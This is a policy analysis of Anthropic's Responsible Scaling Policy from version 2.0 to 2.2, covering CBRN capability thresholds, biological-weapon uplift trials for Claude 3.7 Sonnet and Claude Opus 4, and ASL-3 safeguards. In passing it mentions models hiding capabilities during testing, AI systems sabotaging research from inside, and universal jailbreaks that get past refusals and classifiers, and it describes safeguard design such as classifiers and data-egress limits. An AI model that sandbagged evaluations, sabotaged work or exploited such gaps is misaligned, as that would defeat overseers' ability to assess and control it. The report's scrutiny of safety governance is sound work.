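| Trained biologists improve greatly and novices hardly at all | The model meets the ASL-3 definition if the added risk is substantial | The model is below the threshold |
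| The model greatly helps with destructive cyberattacks | The model meets the ASL-3 definition if the added risk is substantial | No threshold applies, and Anthropic continues to investigate |

Version 2.0 is stricter than version 1.0 when the evidence is incomplete. It is more lenient when a model does well on a test but staff can explain why the result isn't alarming, and when the danger comes from specialists or cyberattacks.

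### Was the new policy vaguer?

Anthropic said it abandoned preset tests because they might miss new dangers or trigger long before a model is dangerous. The most accurate tests also changed too often for the board of directors to approve each one beforehand. Anthropic had already run into this problem. In its review of the policy's first year, it reported that staff had replaced the sample self-replication tasks in version 1.0 with tests they thought were better, although on one reading the policy required a public amendment for that.

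Anthropic extended the testing interval from three months to six, arguing that the shorter interval had forced teams to put frequent evaluations ahead of more thorough ones. It also dropped the sixfold buffer, which it said its methods could not reliably predict.

Critics thought the rewrite had made the policy vaguer and easier to bend. Outsiders could have checked the self-replication tasks and pass mark in version 1.0. In version 2.0, Anthropic's staff choose the tests, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the results are good enough, even though a chief executive has strong commercial reasons to release a model. If a model scores higher than expected, the company can reconsider which scores are cause for concern. Some critics had expected the commitments to become more specific as Anthropic learned more about the risks, but thought they had become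 less specific.

This criticism is stronger for self-replication than for weapons, because version 1.0 never included a weapons test or a pass mark, and the new definition gives more detail about the attackers, the time they have and the baseline. However, the 1% rule and the sixfold buffer had also applied to weapons tests, and version 2.0 has no equivalent numbers. Outsiders knew that Anthropic had not fully met the buffer requirement partly because it was stated as a number.

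In exchange, Anthropic promised to publish summaries of its Capability Reports when it released models and, where possible, to describe the test results that would indicate a model was no longer safe under ASL-2. The value of this promise depended on how much the company chose to publish.

### Claude 3.7 Sonnet

In February 2025, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model that can reason at length before it answers. The *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* gives far more detail about weapons tests than the company had published for Claude 3. It describes six kinds of biological test and gives the limits and results for most of them, but Anthropic kept some other limits and results secret.

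Staff tested six versions of the model from different stages of development. Some versions did better on weapons and others on cyberattacks or autonomous work, so the internal report used the highest score any version achieved. One team ran the tests and wrote the report, and another criticised it. The early results were complicated enough that the two teams exchanged several rounds of feedback before the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made their decision.

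| Test | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| People write plans with or without the model | An average of 80% with the model indicates ASL-3; an uplift of up to 2.8 times is acceptable | Averages of 50% and 57%; uplift of about 2.1 times |
| Outside experts question the model over three days | No fixed limit | The model makes critical errors and does not warrant ASL-3 |
| The model carries out a virology exercise with 13 parts | Below 50% rules out ASL-3; above 80% indicates it | 69.7% |
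| The model answers virology questions with images | Consistent expert-level performance in every subfield | Above the human baseline |
| The model answers 33 questions about biological weapons | As good as experts or better on at least 27 | Better than experts on 17 |
| The model answers four sets of questions about laboratory skills | Human level or better on all four | Scores too high for the test to be useful |

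The writing trial came closest to the comparison in the definition. Participants had 12 hours over two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other group also had a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. Participants from Sepal, an outside company, averaged 24% without the model and 50% with it, while Anthropic employees averaged 27% and 57%.

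Anthropic had decided in advance that an average score of 80% with the model would indicate ASL-3 capabilities, and that scores below 50% would suggest several key steps were wrong. The averages of 50% and 57% fell between those limits. Anthropic had also estimated that an uplift of at least five times in a realistic trial would add significant risk, and that an uplift of no more than 2.8 times would keep the risk acceptable. The measured uplift was 2.1 times, below both thresholds.

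A fivefold uplift was impossible in this trial, because people who score 24% without a model can improve by a factor of at most 4.2, even if the model helps them write perfect plans. The limit of 2.8 was attainable, since it corresponds to an average score of about 67% for the Sepal participants and 76% for Anthropic's employees.

Anthropic called it conservative to apply a limit meant for realistic trials to written plans, because a real attempt also requires materials, equipment, persistence and practical skill. Those requirements do make a real attempt much harder, but the uplift in an average score can be smaller than the uplift in the chance of completing a whole project. Suppose a project has four stages, and a model raises a novice's chance of success at each from 50% to 70%. The uplift at each stage is 1.4 times, but the chance of completing all four rises from about 6% to 24%, an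 uplift of 3.8 times. Anthropic acknowledged that it was unsure how uplift in a test translates into real-world uplift, and said its best estimates relied on a probabilistic model.

The trial was also much shorter than the year in the definition. With more time, the control group might have caught up, or the people with the model might have found and corrected its mistakes. A longer trial might therefore have shown either a higher or a lower uplift.

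Anthropic's conclusion relied heavily on errors in the plans. One of its employees scored 91%, but even the best plan by someone using the model contained mistakes that would have made it fail in reality. Nobody in either group produced a convincing plan without critical failures. The outside experts also found that the model made errors that would prevent success, although it was sometimes more accurate and relevant than its predecessor, the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

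The other tests were less reassuring. The model scored well below the limit on the 33 weapons questions, but its 69.7% on the virology exercise could neither rule out ASL-3 capabilities nor establish them. Like its predecessor, it exceeded the human baseline on the virology questions with images. Anthropic no longer considered the laboratory questions a valid way to rule out ASL-3 because they had become too easy. Retiring a test that can no longer distinguish dangerous models from harmless ones makes sense, but if a developer can drop each test as its models master it, the remaining tests will tend to favour the conclusion that the latest model is safe.

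In the system card, Anthropic used the main table's wording, "create/obtain and deploy", and emphasised that the model still made too many critical errors for a complete project to succeed. It also found that the model gave better advice on key steps and made fewer mistakes at critical points. The appendix used "or" instead of "and", so significant help with obtaining or producing a weapon would have been enough on its own, and Anthropic would have had to explain why this improvement was not significant.

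The published tests also covered only biological weapons, one of the four classes. Within that class, Anthropic focused on the threats with the largest consequences, such as pandemics. It ran no chemical tests of its own and relied on analysis by the British and American AI safety institutes. For nuclear and radiological weapons, it relied on the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which had been evaluating Anthropic's models under a formal partnership since February 2024. To protect secrets, the agency gave Anthropic only general guidance and high-level metrics, and Anthropic did not publish the results. Outsiders had no way to check the case for chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons.

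Anthropic concluded that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was far enough below the threshold to stay under ASL-2, but it sped up its work on classifiers and monitoring and warned of "a substantial probability that our next model may require ASL-3 safeguards". After the release, Anthropic decided to give its next, most advanced model stronger protections even if it had not established that the model needed them. It had not yet published a threshold for deciding whether that model also needed ASL-4.

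## March 2025: CBRN-3 gets its name and CBRN-4 is added

Version 2.1 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 31 March 2025. In it, Anthropic named the existing weapons threshold CBRN-3 and added CBRN-4, a higher threshold for models that could help a state's weapons program. Anthropic also withdrew its 2023 promise to define ASL-4 before training a model that needed ASL-3 protections.

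### The lower threshold

The lower threshold changed only in name. Both wordings from version 2.0 remained, and they still conflicted over whether help with obtaining a weapon is enough on its own to meet the threshold. Anthropic had aimed to clear up unintentional ambiguities in the next update, so it probably had not noticed this one or did not think it mattered.

Anthropic keeps two copies of version 2.1 on its website. Their thresholds, appendix and changelog are identical. The copies differ only in one link and in their contents pages, one of which does not list the changelog.

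### What the numbers mean

Anthropic did not explain the numbers in the thresholds' names. They match the tiers of protection for weapons but not for AI research. A model reaches AI R&D-4 if it can fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic, and AI R&D-5 if it can dramatically accelerate AI progress. The table shows the protections Anthropic attached to each threshold.

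| Threshold | Deployment standard | Security standard |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN-3 | ASL-3 | ASL-3 |
| CBRN-4 | ASL-4 expected | ASL-4 expected |
| AI R&D-4 | No upgrade required | ASL-3 |
| AI R&D-5 | No upgrade specified | At least ASL-4 |

A model that reached AI R&D-4 but not CBRN-3 could therefore go on sale with ASL-2 protections against misuse, as long as Anthropic guarded its weights under ASL-3. This makes some sense, because the ASL-3 deployment standard mainly stops customers from using a model to cause a catastrophe, and a model that can do a junior researcher's job doesn't necessarily help with that. But someone who stole the model could use it to build more dangerous ones. Anthropic also had to explain in writing how it had dealt with the risk that such a model might pursue goals of its own.

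In version 2.0, a model could reach a single threshold either by automating a junior researcher's work or by dramatically accelerating AI progress. In version 2.1, Anthropic made these separate thresholds with different protections.

### Two definitions of CBRN-4

A model reaches CBRN-4 if it can "substantially uplift CBRN development capabilities of moderately resourced state programs" that have expert teams. Anthropic gave three examples of how a model might do this:

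- **Novel weapons design.** The model helps a program develop a weapon that nobody has made before.
- **Substantial acceleration.** A program that would have needed ten years to develop a weapon finishes in five.
- **A dramatic reduction in technical barriers.** The model solves a problem that had stopped the program's own experts.

The examples resemble the three routes to catastrophe in version 1.0 (new methods of attack, lower costs and the spread of capabilities), but this time Anthropic specified who would benefit.

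CBRN-3 mainly concerns how many people could build a weapon, while CBRN-4 concerns what a capable organisation could build and how quickly. Few states run CBRN weapons programs, but those that do have laboratories, money and staff that novices lack, so they are more likely to turn good advice into a working weapon. Anthropic did not make this argument. It justified CBRN-3 by the number of people who might become dangerous, but gave no corresponding reason for CBRN-4.

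Anthropic also left out several details that it had included for novices. CBRN-4 has no time limit and no baseline beyond the policy's general aim of measuring risk relative to 2023, and Anthropic did not say how much money a "moderately resourced" program has. The baseline is harder to choose for experts because a state's scientists can draw on colleagues, laboratory experience and perhaps secret records of earlier programs. Comparing the model only with the online resources of 2023 would therefore exaggerate its uplift.

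CBRN-4 also covers only the development of weapons, whereas CBRN-3 includes deployment. A model that helped a state deliver a weapon it already had, but not develop a new one, would not reach CBRN-4.

Anthropic quantified its AI R&D-5 threshold but neither of its CBRN thresholds. It estimated that effective compute had grown about 35-fold per year between 2018 and 2024, and set the AI R&D-5 threshold at two years of such growth in one year. That is 35 times 35, which Anthropic rounded to a thousandfold increase.

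In the appendix, Anthropic repeated the general definition of CBRN-4 and added a working definition. A model reaches the threshold if it enables a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists to "approximate the capabilities of a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team". Unlike the general definition, the working definition uses the state only as a standard of comparison, so the team receiving help need not work for one. It also leaves out chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons.

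The working definition is probably easier to test, because Anthropic can recruit biologists with recent doctorates for an experiment but not a state weapons program. However, it measures how good the team becomes rather than how much a program improves, which is what the general definition measures. Suppose experts scored teams from 0 to 100 on their ability to develop a biological weapon, and gave entry-level biologists 30 and a world-class team 90. A model that raised the biologists' score to 60 would double it, which most people would call a substantial uplift, but the biologists would still be far from world class.

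Four invented cases show where the definitions disagree:

| What the model does | General definition | Working definition |
|---|---|---|
| Halves the time a state needs to develop a nuclear weapon | Reached | Not reached, because the weapon is not biological |
| Raises a private team of entry-level biologists to world-class level | Not reached, because there is no state program | Reached |
| Doubles the score of a state's entry-level biologists, who remain far below world class | Reached | Not reached, because the team is not good enough |
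| Helps a state's experienced weapons biologists design something new | Reached | Not reached, because the team starts above entry level |

The private team is the least troubling of the four cases where the two definitions disagree. A model that can do so much for private biologists could almost certainly do the same for biologists who work for a state, so it would probably meet the general definition too. In the other three cases, the working definition is more lenient, and Anthropic could classify a model as below CBRN-4 even though it substantially helps a state.

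Anthropic introduced the working definition with the words "We currently define this as", which suggests that the definition takes priority. The word "currently" also suggests that Anthropic expected to revise it. However, Anthropic's testing rules suggest that the definition doesn't take priority, since staff could hardly argue that they had covered every serious threat if they ignored nuclear programs.

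### A biologist between the thresholds

The table compares CBRN-3 with both definitions of CBRN-4.

| Element | CBRN-3 | CBRN-4, general definition | CBRN-4, working definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | Individuals or groups | Moderately resourced state programs | A team, with or without a state |
| Starting skill | Basic STEM background | Relevant expert teams | Entry-level PhD biologists |
| Outcome | Significant help to obtain, produce or deploy a weapon (the main table has "create/obtain and deploy") | Substantial uplift in developing weapons | Approximately the capabilities of a world-class state-backed team |
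| Weapon class | CBRN | CBRN | Biological |
| Safeguards | ASL-3 deployment and security | ASL-4 for both, expected | ASL-4 for both, expected |

In October 2024, no threshold covered attackers with specialist training. CBRN-4 filled only part of that gap, as another invented case shows. A biologist with a recent PhD, working alone and without state backing, attempts a weapons project with 40 difficult steps. She uses a model that gives correct advice on 90% of the steps, and its errors are independent.

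A novice who follows all the advice will complete the project in about 1.5% of attempts, because one uncorrected mistake ruins it. The biologist recognises and corrects four out of five mistakes, which leaves 2% of her steps wrong, so she succeeds in about 45% of attempts. If she would have succeeded in 5% without the model, the model makes her nine times as likely to succeed. A world-class state team would succeed in, say, 95%.

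This model could be below both thresholds. Novices still nearly always fail, so Anthropic's staff could reasonably conclude that the model does not significantly help them. The biologist's improvement does not count towards CBRN-3, because Anthropic assumes for that threshold that attackers start with no specialised expertise. It doesn't count towards CBRN-4 either, because she is not a state program or a team, and a 45% success rate is far below that of the best state teams. If Anthropic had no other concerns about the model, ASL-2 would continue to apply.

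In practice, a model that helps a biologist this much will often help novices significantly too, especially if they have a year to learn. It would then reach CBRN-3, and Anthropic would have to apply ASL-3 protections against misuse by anyone, including the biologist. The gap matters when a model takes expertise to use well, for example because its mistakes are hard to spot. Version 2.1 would not automatically have required stronger protections for such a model, but Anthropic reserved the right to add thresholds as its understanding improved, so it could have closed the gap once it recognised the case.

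### Protections that did not exist yet

Anthropic had already written the requirements for CBRN-3. For CBRN-4, it said only that it expected to require ASL-4 protections and would describe them in a future update. Anthropic indicated in the entry for AI R&D-5 that ASL-4 security would protect model weights against theft by state-level attackers. It also planned to strengthen its defences against employees working for a foreign state as it prepared for ASL-4. It did not describe the ASL-4 deployment standard.

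Anthropic promised to describe the protections for every threshold as soon as feasible, and at the latest before it trained or deployed a model that reached that threshold. It could meet the deployment deadline by delaying a release. The training deadline is harder to meet, because developers learn much of what a model can do by testing it after training. Unless staff predicted that a model would reach CBRN-4 or noticed partway through training, Anthropic might find out only after it had missed the deadline.

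Anthropic had to rule out CBRN-4 in the same way as CBRN-3, but version 2.1 had emergency measures only for models that needed ASL-3 protections Anthropic could not yet provide, with no equivalent for ASL-4. If a model was found to have possibly reached CBRN-4, Anthropic would have had to write a new standard, meet it and delay the release for an unknown length of time. This gave the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who would make that finding, a strong incentive to avoid it.

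### Why ASL-3 security leaves out some state attackers

In version 1.0, Anthropic intended ASL-3 security to make theft by states expensive but not impossible. Since version 2.0, the standard has covered state hackers only when they use broad, untargeted techniques. It doesn't cover those who target Anthropic specifically, such as by inventing a new method of attack or recruiting an employee.

The exclusion relied on further testing to confirm that a model would not meaningfully help these attackers, but in October 2024 Anthropic had not yet published a threshold for that testing. In March 2025 it added one for CBRN weapons, called CBRN-4.

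The argument is that a stolen model makes a state's weapons program more dangerous only if the model can do something useful that the program's own experts cannot. If Anthropic shows that the model is far below CBRN-4, a stolen copy should not help the program much, so ASL-3 security doesn't have to stop a determined state. Version 2.1 required Anthropic to run this follow-up assessment while upgrading a model's protections and to finish it before release.

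A finding that a model is below CBRN-4 supports excluding states, but does not fully justify it. CBRN-4 requires substantial uplift, while Anthropic's reason for excluding states is that the model would not even "meaningfully" help them. If a model shortened a ten-year weapons program by one year, Anthropic could reasonably say that the uplift was not substantial, but the state would still have its weapon a year earlier. Under the working definition, a model could even help a state considerably and remain below CBRN-4, as long as it did not raise entry-level biologists to world-class level.

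States could also use a stolen model for chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons, which the working definition excludes, or for cyberattacks, for which Anthropic still had no threshold. A state might pass the weights on to a terrorist group, one of the attackers that ASL-3 security is supposed to stop. Testing whether the model helps state experts does not address that danger.

Anthropic may still have been right not to require ASL-3 security to stop states that are willing to spend heavily on a single target. Even without this requirement, it expected ASL-3 security to need roughly 5–10% of its employees working on security or closely related tasks, and stopping such states is much harder. If every model that could help novices also needed protection against them, Anthropic might have had to hold back models whose main danger came from much weaker attackers. Whether the exclusion is justified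 therefore depends heavily on the quality of the CBRN-4 assessment.

### The promise to define ASL-4

The plan in version 1.0 to define one safety level at a time came with a promise to stay a step ahead of the models. Anthropic expressed it in several ways:

- It would "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3".
- It would define ASL-4 evaluations before it first trained ASL-3 models, meaning before it continued training past the point where the ASL-3 tests triggered.
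- It would, by the same point in training, develop a definition of ASL-4 capabilities and procedures for detecting warning signs of them.

These wordings require slightly different things. Anthropic explained in a footnote that a term such as "ASL-4" referred primarily to a set of safety measures, so a promise to define ASL-4 would include writing those measures. The other wordings require only a description of the dangerous capabilities and tests for them. Anthropic already expected the tests to be difficult to design, partly because a model at that level might realise it was being tested and hide what it could do.

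Anthropic first weakened the promise in version 2.0. It said it was still working on the ASL-4 thresholds and would add them to the policy. If a model had passed an ASL-3 threshold, Anthropic would assess it against the ASL-4 thresholds before deploying it, rather than define the tests before training it. Anthropic did not list this among the notable changes in the changelog.

Anthropic dropped the promise entirely in version 2.1. It explained in the changelog that keeping the promise would add unnecessary complexity, because thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". Instead, it committed to reconsidering the whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its protections, adding any for which the new protections would be insufficient, and checking that the model was far enough below those.

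Anthropic's reason is partly right. Version 1.0 grouped different dangers into one level. By 2025 each threshold had its own requirements, and AI R&D-4 called for only half of the ASL-3 protections, so "the ASL-4 evaluations" no longer referred to one obvious set of tests.

But Anthropic could have adapted the promise instead of withdrawing it. For each danger, it could have committed to define the next threshold and its tests before training a model that reached the current one. It had just defined the next threshold for CBRN weapons, CBRN-4. The new commitment allows Anthropic to add thresholds while it is upgrading a model's protections, when it may already have seen the model's test results. Setting the threshold and tests beforehand would leave it less room to adjust them to suit a model it wants to release.

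The withdrawal attracted attention in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections. Until then, Anthropic had released all its models under ASL-2. On the day of the release, the journalist Garrison Lovely reported in Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* that the company had still not publicly defined ASL-4. A spokesperson told him that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and that in October 2024 Anthropic had changed how the levels worked.

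After the article appeared, Anthropic pointed out that its current policy defined capability thresholds for ASL-4. Lovely added this response to the article, but noted that the original promise had also included warning-sign evaluations, which the policy still lacked. He also clarified that Anthropic had disclosed the change in a document linked from the page listing the policy's versions. On the page itself, Anthropic described version 2.1 as "minor updates" and announced the new commitment without mentioning the one it replaced.

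Whether Anthropic kept its original promise depends on which wording of the promise one uses. Anthropic defined capabilities that would require ASL-4 less than two months before it released Claude Opus 4, and it may already have been training the model by then. It tested the model against the CBRN-4 threshold before the release, but had not specified those tests in the policy. By the release, it had not written the ASL-4 protections.

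Anthropic did not break the rules in force at the time of the release, because it had already changed them. The criticism that it backtracked is still fair, because it dropped a specific commitment shortly before that commitment would have applied. The word "quietly" is only partly fair, because the changelog plainly states the withdrawal and the reason for it.

Lovely asked what a commitment is worth if a company can withdraw it without public scrutiny. The spokesperson disagreed that Anthropic could change the policy at any time, citing the requirement that the board approve changes in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Obsolete questioned how much protection the Trust offered. TIME had reported that the Trust would appoint three of Anthropic's five directors by November 2024, but six months after that date the company's website listed only four directors in total.

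Lovely accepted that Anthropic should revise its plans as it learns more, but argued that it should distinguish clarifications from abandoned commitments and clearly flag any change significant enough to involve the Trust. By that standard, Anthropic's website should have mentioned the withdrawal, because the company must consult the Trust on every change to the policy.

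## May 2025: Claude Opus 4 and the decision on CBRN-3

Version 2.2 of the Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. In what it called "a minor revision", Anthropic changed only a footnote about which employees the ASL-3 Security Standard has to stop from stealing a model's weights. The wording of CBRN-3 and CBRN-4 stayed the same.

### Leaving out insiders

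Until then, the standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2 excludes every insider whom a state has compromised and every "sophisticated insider", whatever their motive. Anthropic defines sophisticated insiders by their access, not their skill. The term includes anyone who has standing access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access. The standard still covers all other employees, whom Anthropic calls basic insiders.

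Anthropic's main worry about CBRN-3 was that many novices would get access to a version of the model without safeguards. It thought a universal jailbreak was more likely to cause this than a theft. Someone who finds a way of writing prompts that reliably gets past both the model's refusals and the classifiers around it can post it online for anyone with an account to copy. A thief needs powerful computers to run the model and may prefer to keep it secret. Anthropic added that relatively few employees could steal a model, so excluding them would not change the risk much.

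The argument is plausible, but it depends on how often each event happens and how long the access lasts. Suppose people find five universal jailbreaks a year, each works for two weeks before Anthropic patches it, and 50 dangerous novices use each one. That makes 500 person-weeks of unguarded access a year. Now suppose a thief publishes the weights and 50 dangerous novices use them for two years, which makes 5,200 person-weeks. If the chance of such a theft is 2% a year, theft adds an average of 104 person-weeks a year, about a fifth as much as the jailbreaks. If the chance is 10%, theft adds 520, slightly more than the jailbreaks.

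Continuous access may also be worth more than the same number of weeks in short bursts. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the report Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4, explains that most of the ways a model could add to CBRN risk involve long projects and repeated conversations. A patch might therefore cut off a novice halfway through a project, but Anthropic could not patch a stolen copy. Anthropic warned that stolen weights could give attackers the "persistent and unfettered access" on which the main threats depend. Few employees could steal the weights, but this is only partly reassuring because a single theft would be enough to give attackers that access.

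Critics objected that outsiders could not tell how many employees the exclusion covered. Anthropic did not define "systems that process model weights", and a broad reading could include much of its technical staff. The company's security measures add to this concern, because anyone eligible to request temporary access to the weights counts as a sophisticated insider. To get that access, employees have to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval.

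The exclusion might also weaken protection against attackers the standard is still supposed to stop. Criminal hackers often break into a company by taking over an employee's account or computer. If Anthropic doesn't have to withstand a dishonest engineer with access to the weights, a gang that controls an honest engineer's account could exploit the same weakness. The requirement for a second person's approval helps, because one stolen account is not enough. The critics also thought people might steal a valuable model for commercial reasons and then let it spread, although they had some sympathy for the view that theft matters less for CBRN-3. They objected more strongly to the exclusion for AI R&D-4. Anthropic had said the danger there came mostly from AI systems sabotaging its work from inside, but a stolen model could also speed up AI research by less careful developers.

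The timing of the decision also mattered, because version 2.2 required Anthropic to apply ASL-3 security, or an equivalent interim measure, once it could not rule out CBRN-3. If Anthropic reached that point before the security standard changed on 14 May, and its security met only the new standard, it would have broken its own rules for a time. There are innocent explanations, as the critics accepted. Anthropic might have used costly temporary measures until the standard changed, or decided about the model only afterwards. It said it decided in the lead-up to the release but gave no date, so outsiders could not check.

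Critics later asked whether the exclusion extended to staff at the cloud companies that run Anthropic's models, because some of those staff can physically reach the machines. An Anthropic employee replied in an online discussion that they had taken "sophisticated insiders" to mean people with authorised access to the weights, most of whom work at Anthropic. The employee did not know why the policy used a different phrase. The policy's wording, which the board approved, is broader than the employee's explanation. Under the employee's reading, the standard still covers data-centre staff who can touch a machine but are not authorised to access the weights. The employee believed that Anthropic met the standard, but did not claim to know every detail of how it had checked its partners' security.

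### Activating ASL-3 without a finding

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 and a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, under ASL-2. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) covers both models. The company could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached CBRN-3, though it had not concluded that the model had. It could rule out the need for ASL-4. It described the ASL-3 protections as precautionary and provisional.

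Anthropic followed the same process for Claude Opus 4 as for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Several outside testers told Anthropic that the new model's behavior was qualitatively different from that of any model they had tested before.

Anthropic announced the decision as a choice, saying that the policy let it use a higher standard than it was sure a model needed. The company could have chosen ASL-3 early to gain practice with the protections, as it had planned since February. But version 2.2 of the policy required ASL-3 once the evidence failed to rule out CBRN-3.

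Whether the protections were voluntary or required affects how Anthropic could reverse the decision. If they were voluntary, Anthropic could remove them at any time. If they were required because Anthropic could not rule out that the model had passed the threshold, it would first have to rule that out, which it had been unable to do in May. Anthropic's statement fits the stricter reading, since it said that it was still evaluating the model and might return to ASL-2 if it concluded that the model had not passed the threshold.

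### What the new protections covered

The main new protection was the set of real-time classifiers that Anthropic had outlined in October 2024. The company first described three kinds of use: prohibited, clearly permissible, and permissible but related to the threats it was worried about. It used these descriptions to generate artificial examples, then trained the classifiers on them to separate harmful conversations from legitimate ones. The third category matters because scientists often ask questions that overlap with an attacker's. Organisations that Anthropic has vetted can get exemptions from some of the blocking.

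Anthropic also pays people who report universal jailbreaks, searches public forums and black markets for such jailbreaks, and runs slower checks on past conversations. It aims to strengthen the classifiers against a newly discovered jailbreak within days or weeks. In one test with simple harmful requests, Claude Opus 4 gave harmless responses 98.43% of the time without the new safeguards and 98.76% with them. The safeguards blocked every harmful answer when Anthropic repeated the biology requests with them on. This test gives little evidence of resistance to skilled attackers, and earlier attempts to break the classifiers had produced a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks. Anthropic said it had found fixes for the weaknesses they exposed.

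Anthropic added more than 100 security controls and reported that 5.2% of its employees worked on security or related tasks, just inside the 5–10% it had expected to need. One control, which it considered unusual, limited how fast data could leave the systems that hold the model weights. If a model's files took up 1,000 gigabytes and the limit were one gigabyte an hour, a thief would need about six weeks to copy the model and would probably be noticed before then. Anthropic did not publish its actual limits, which were still preliminary.

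CBRN-3 covers four classes of weapon, but the classifiers, an important layer of ASL-3, covered only biological weapons on the day Anthropic announced that it had adopted the standard. Anthropic disclosed this in a footnote and said it was considering extending the classifiers to some of the other threats. The model's training to refuse harmful requests applied to all four classes, and Anthropic had some other measures against chemical risks.

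The table compares the threshold with what Anthropic tested and what it built the new deployment protections to prevent.

| Element | CBRN-3 in version 2.2 | Anthropic's tests | New deployment protections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Biological; partners assessed the others | Classifiers for biological weapons only, at first |
| Help | Significant help to create or obtain, and deploy, a weapon (the appendix has "or" throughout) | Help with long tasks that have many steps | Help with extended projects from start to finish |
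| Comparison | 2023-level online resources | Tools available in 2023 | What is possible without large language models |
| Main route to misuse | Not specified | Testers mostly used models without safeguards | Universal jailbreaks |

Anthropic interpreted the threshold more narrowly when designing protections, without formally changing it. The deployment measures did not aim to stop jailbreaks that work only on particular questions, or to hide single facts that anyone can look up. Hiding such facts would do little good, but leaving out narrower jailbreaks is harder to justify, because Anthropic also said that weapons projects often contain one or more "bottleneck steps". A novice who can manage every step but one might get all the help they need from a jailbreak that works on that step alone. Anthropic's approach makes more sense if novices need help at nearly every stage, which is probably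 the usual case.

The conflict between "and" and "or" also remained. Anthropic used the main table's "and" in the system card and in the body of the activation report, but quoted the appendix's "or" in a footnote to that report. The choice of word made no practical difference for Claude Opus 4, because Anthropic applied ASL-3 anyway, but it could matter for Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic placed below the threshold.

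The baseline for the deployment protections also clearly excludes the chatbots of 2023, which the other two baselines may include. This makes it more demanding for a developer, because help that an older chatbot could already have given counts too.

### The planning trial

The most direct evidence came from another trial in which people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Outside companies supplied the participants, who worked in groups of eight to ten for up to two days. As in February, the control group had only basic internet resources, the other participants also had a Claude model without safeguards, and Deloitte graded the plans. This time the model could also do research online.

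The control group averaged 25%. People using Claude Opus 4 averaged 63%, an uplift of 2.53 times, and people using Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 42%, or 1.70 times. Every participant made at least one critical error. Anthropic kept its earlier uplift limits of 2.8 times for acceptable risk and five times for significant added risk.

Claude Opus 4 was therefore within the acceptable range, but Anthropic judged that 2.53 was too close to the limit of 2.8 to rule out CBRN-3. A company applying the limit mechanically could have counted the result in favour of ASL-2. Critics of version 2.0 had feared that Anthropic would use its discretion in interpreting results to excuse high scores, but here it used that discretion to be more cautious.

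The small size of the groups supports Anthropic's caution. Anthropic gave a margin of plus or minus 13 percentage points for both the control group and the Claude Opus 4 group, and 11 for the Claude Sonnet 4 group, but did not explain how it calculated them. If these margins are standard deviations, which describe how much individual scores varied, and each group had nine people, a rough 95% range for the uplift from Claude Opus 4 is 1.8 to 3.6 times. The true uplift could easily have been above the limit. For Claude Sonnet 4, the range is about 1.2 to 2.5 times, entirely below the limit.

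A change in the marking scheme is another reason for caution, because a fixed limit means little if the scoring can change. In February 2025, Anthropic had reported an uplift of about 2.1 times for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Deloitte's updated scheme lowered the same model's figure to 1.53, but Anthropic did not adjust the limit of 2.8. If the new scheme reduced every model's uplift in the same proportion, Claude Opus 4 would have scored about 3.5 under the old one, above the limit, and Claude Sonnet 4 about 2.3. Nobody can know whether the proportions would have held.

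As before, no model could have reached the upper limit, this time because even perfect plans would have given only a fourfold uplift. Anthropic also listed a "raw uplift" of 0.8 as a sign of significant risk. If this meant a gain of 80 percentage points, it was impossible too, since the largest possible gain over the control group was 75. It may instead have meant an average score of 80%, the figure Anthropic had used for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Participants using Claude Opus 4 scored well below that.

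### Experts and automated tests

Deloitte's biosecurity specialists questioned Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 for three days, with and without safeguards, to judge whether releasing either model without ASL-3 protections would meaningfully increase the risk of harm. They reported that Opus 4 posed substantially more risk in some parts of the process of acquiring a weapon but remained poor in other important parts. Sonnet 4 had improved somewhat, but not enough to increase harm. Both models still made critical errors that would have stopped "many actors", though possibly not all, from succeeding.

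| Test | Limit | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People write plans with or without the model | Uplift of up to 2.8 times is acceptable | 2.53 times | 1.70 times |
| The model carries out a first long virology task | Below 50% rules out ASL-3; above 80% indicates it | 83% | 55% |
| The model carries out a second long virology task | The same | 72% | 63.5% |
| The model answers virology questions with images | The experts' average of 22.1% | Above | Above |
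| The model answers 33 questions about biological weapons | As good as experts or better on at least 27 | 17 | 17 |
| The model tries to get round the checks on orders for DNA | Complete success for at least one pathogen | Not reached | Not reached |
| The model answers four sets of questions about laboratory skills | Human level or better on all four | Human level or better on three | Close to human level |

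The virology tasks were the most worrying of the automated tests. SecureBio, Deloitte and Signature Science helped design them, and each task required a model to complete many connected steps using software tools. On the first task, Claude Opus 4 passed the level that Anthropic had said would indicate ASL-3. Its result on the second was between the two limits.

Both results came from five attempts, and the 83% on the first task was the model's best score. Using the best score probably exaggerates how much a novice would gain, since a novice might not recognise the best answer. It is still reasonable for a test meant to rule out danger, because an attacker might be able to tell good answers from bad ones.

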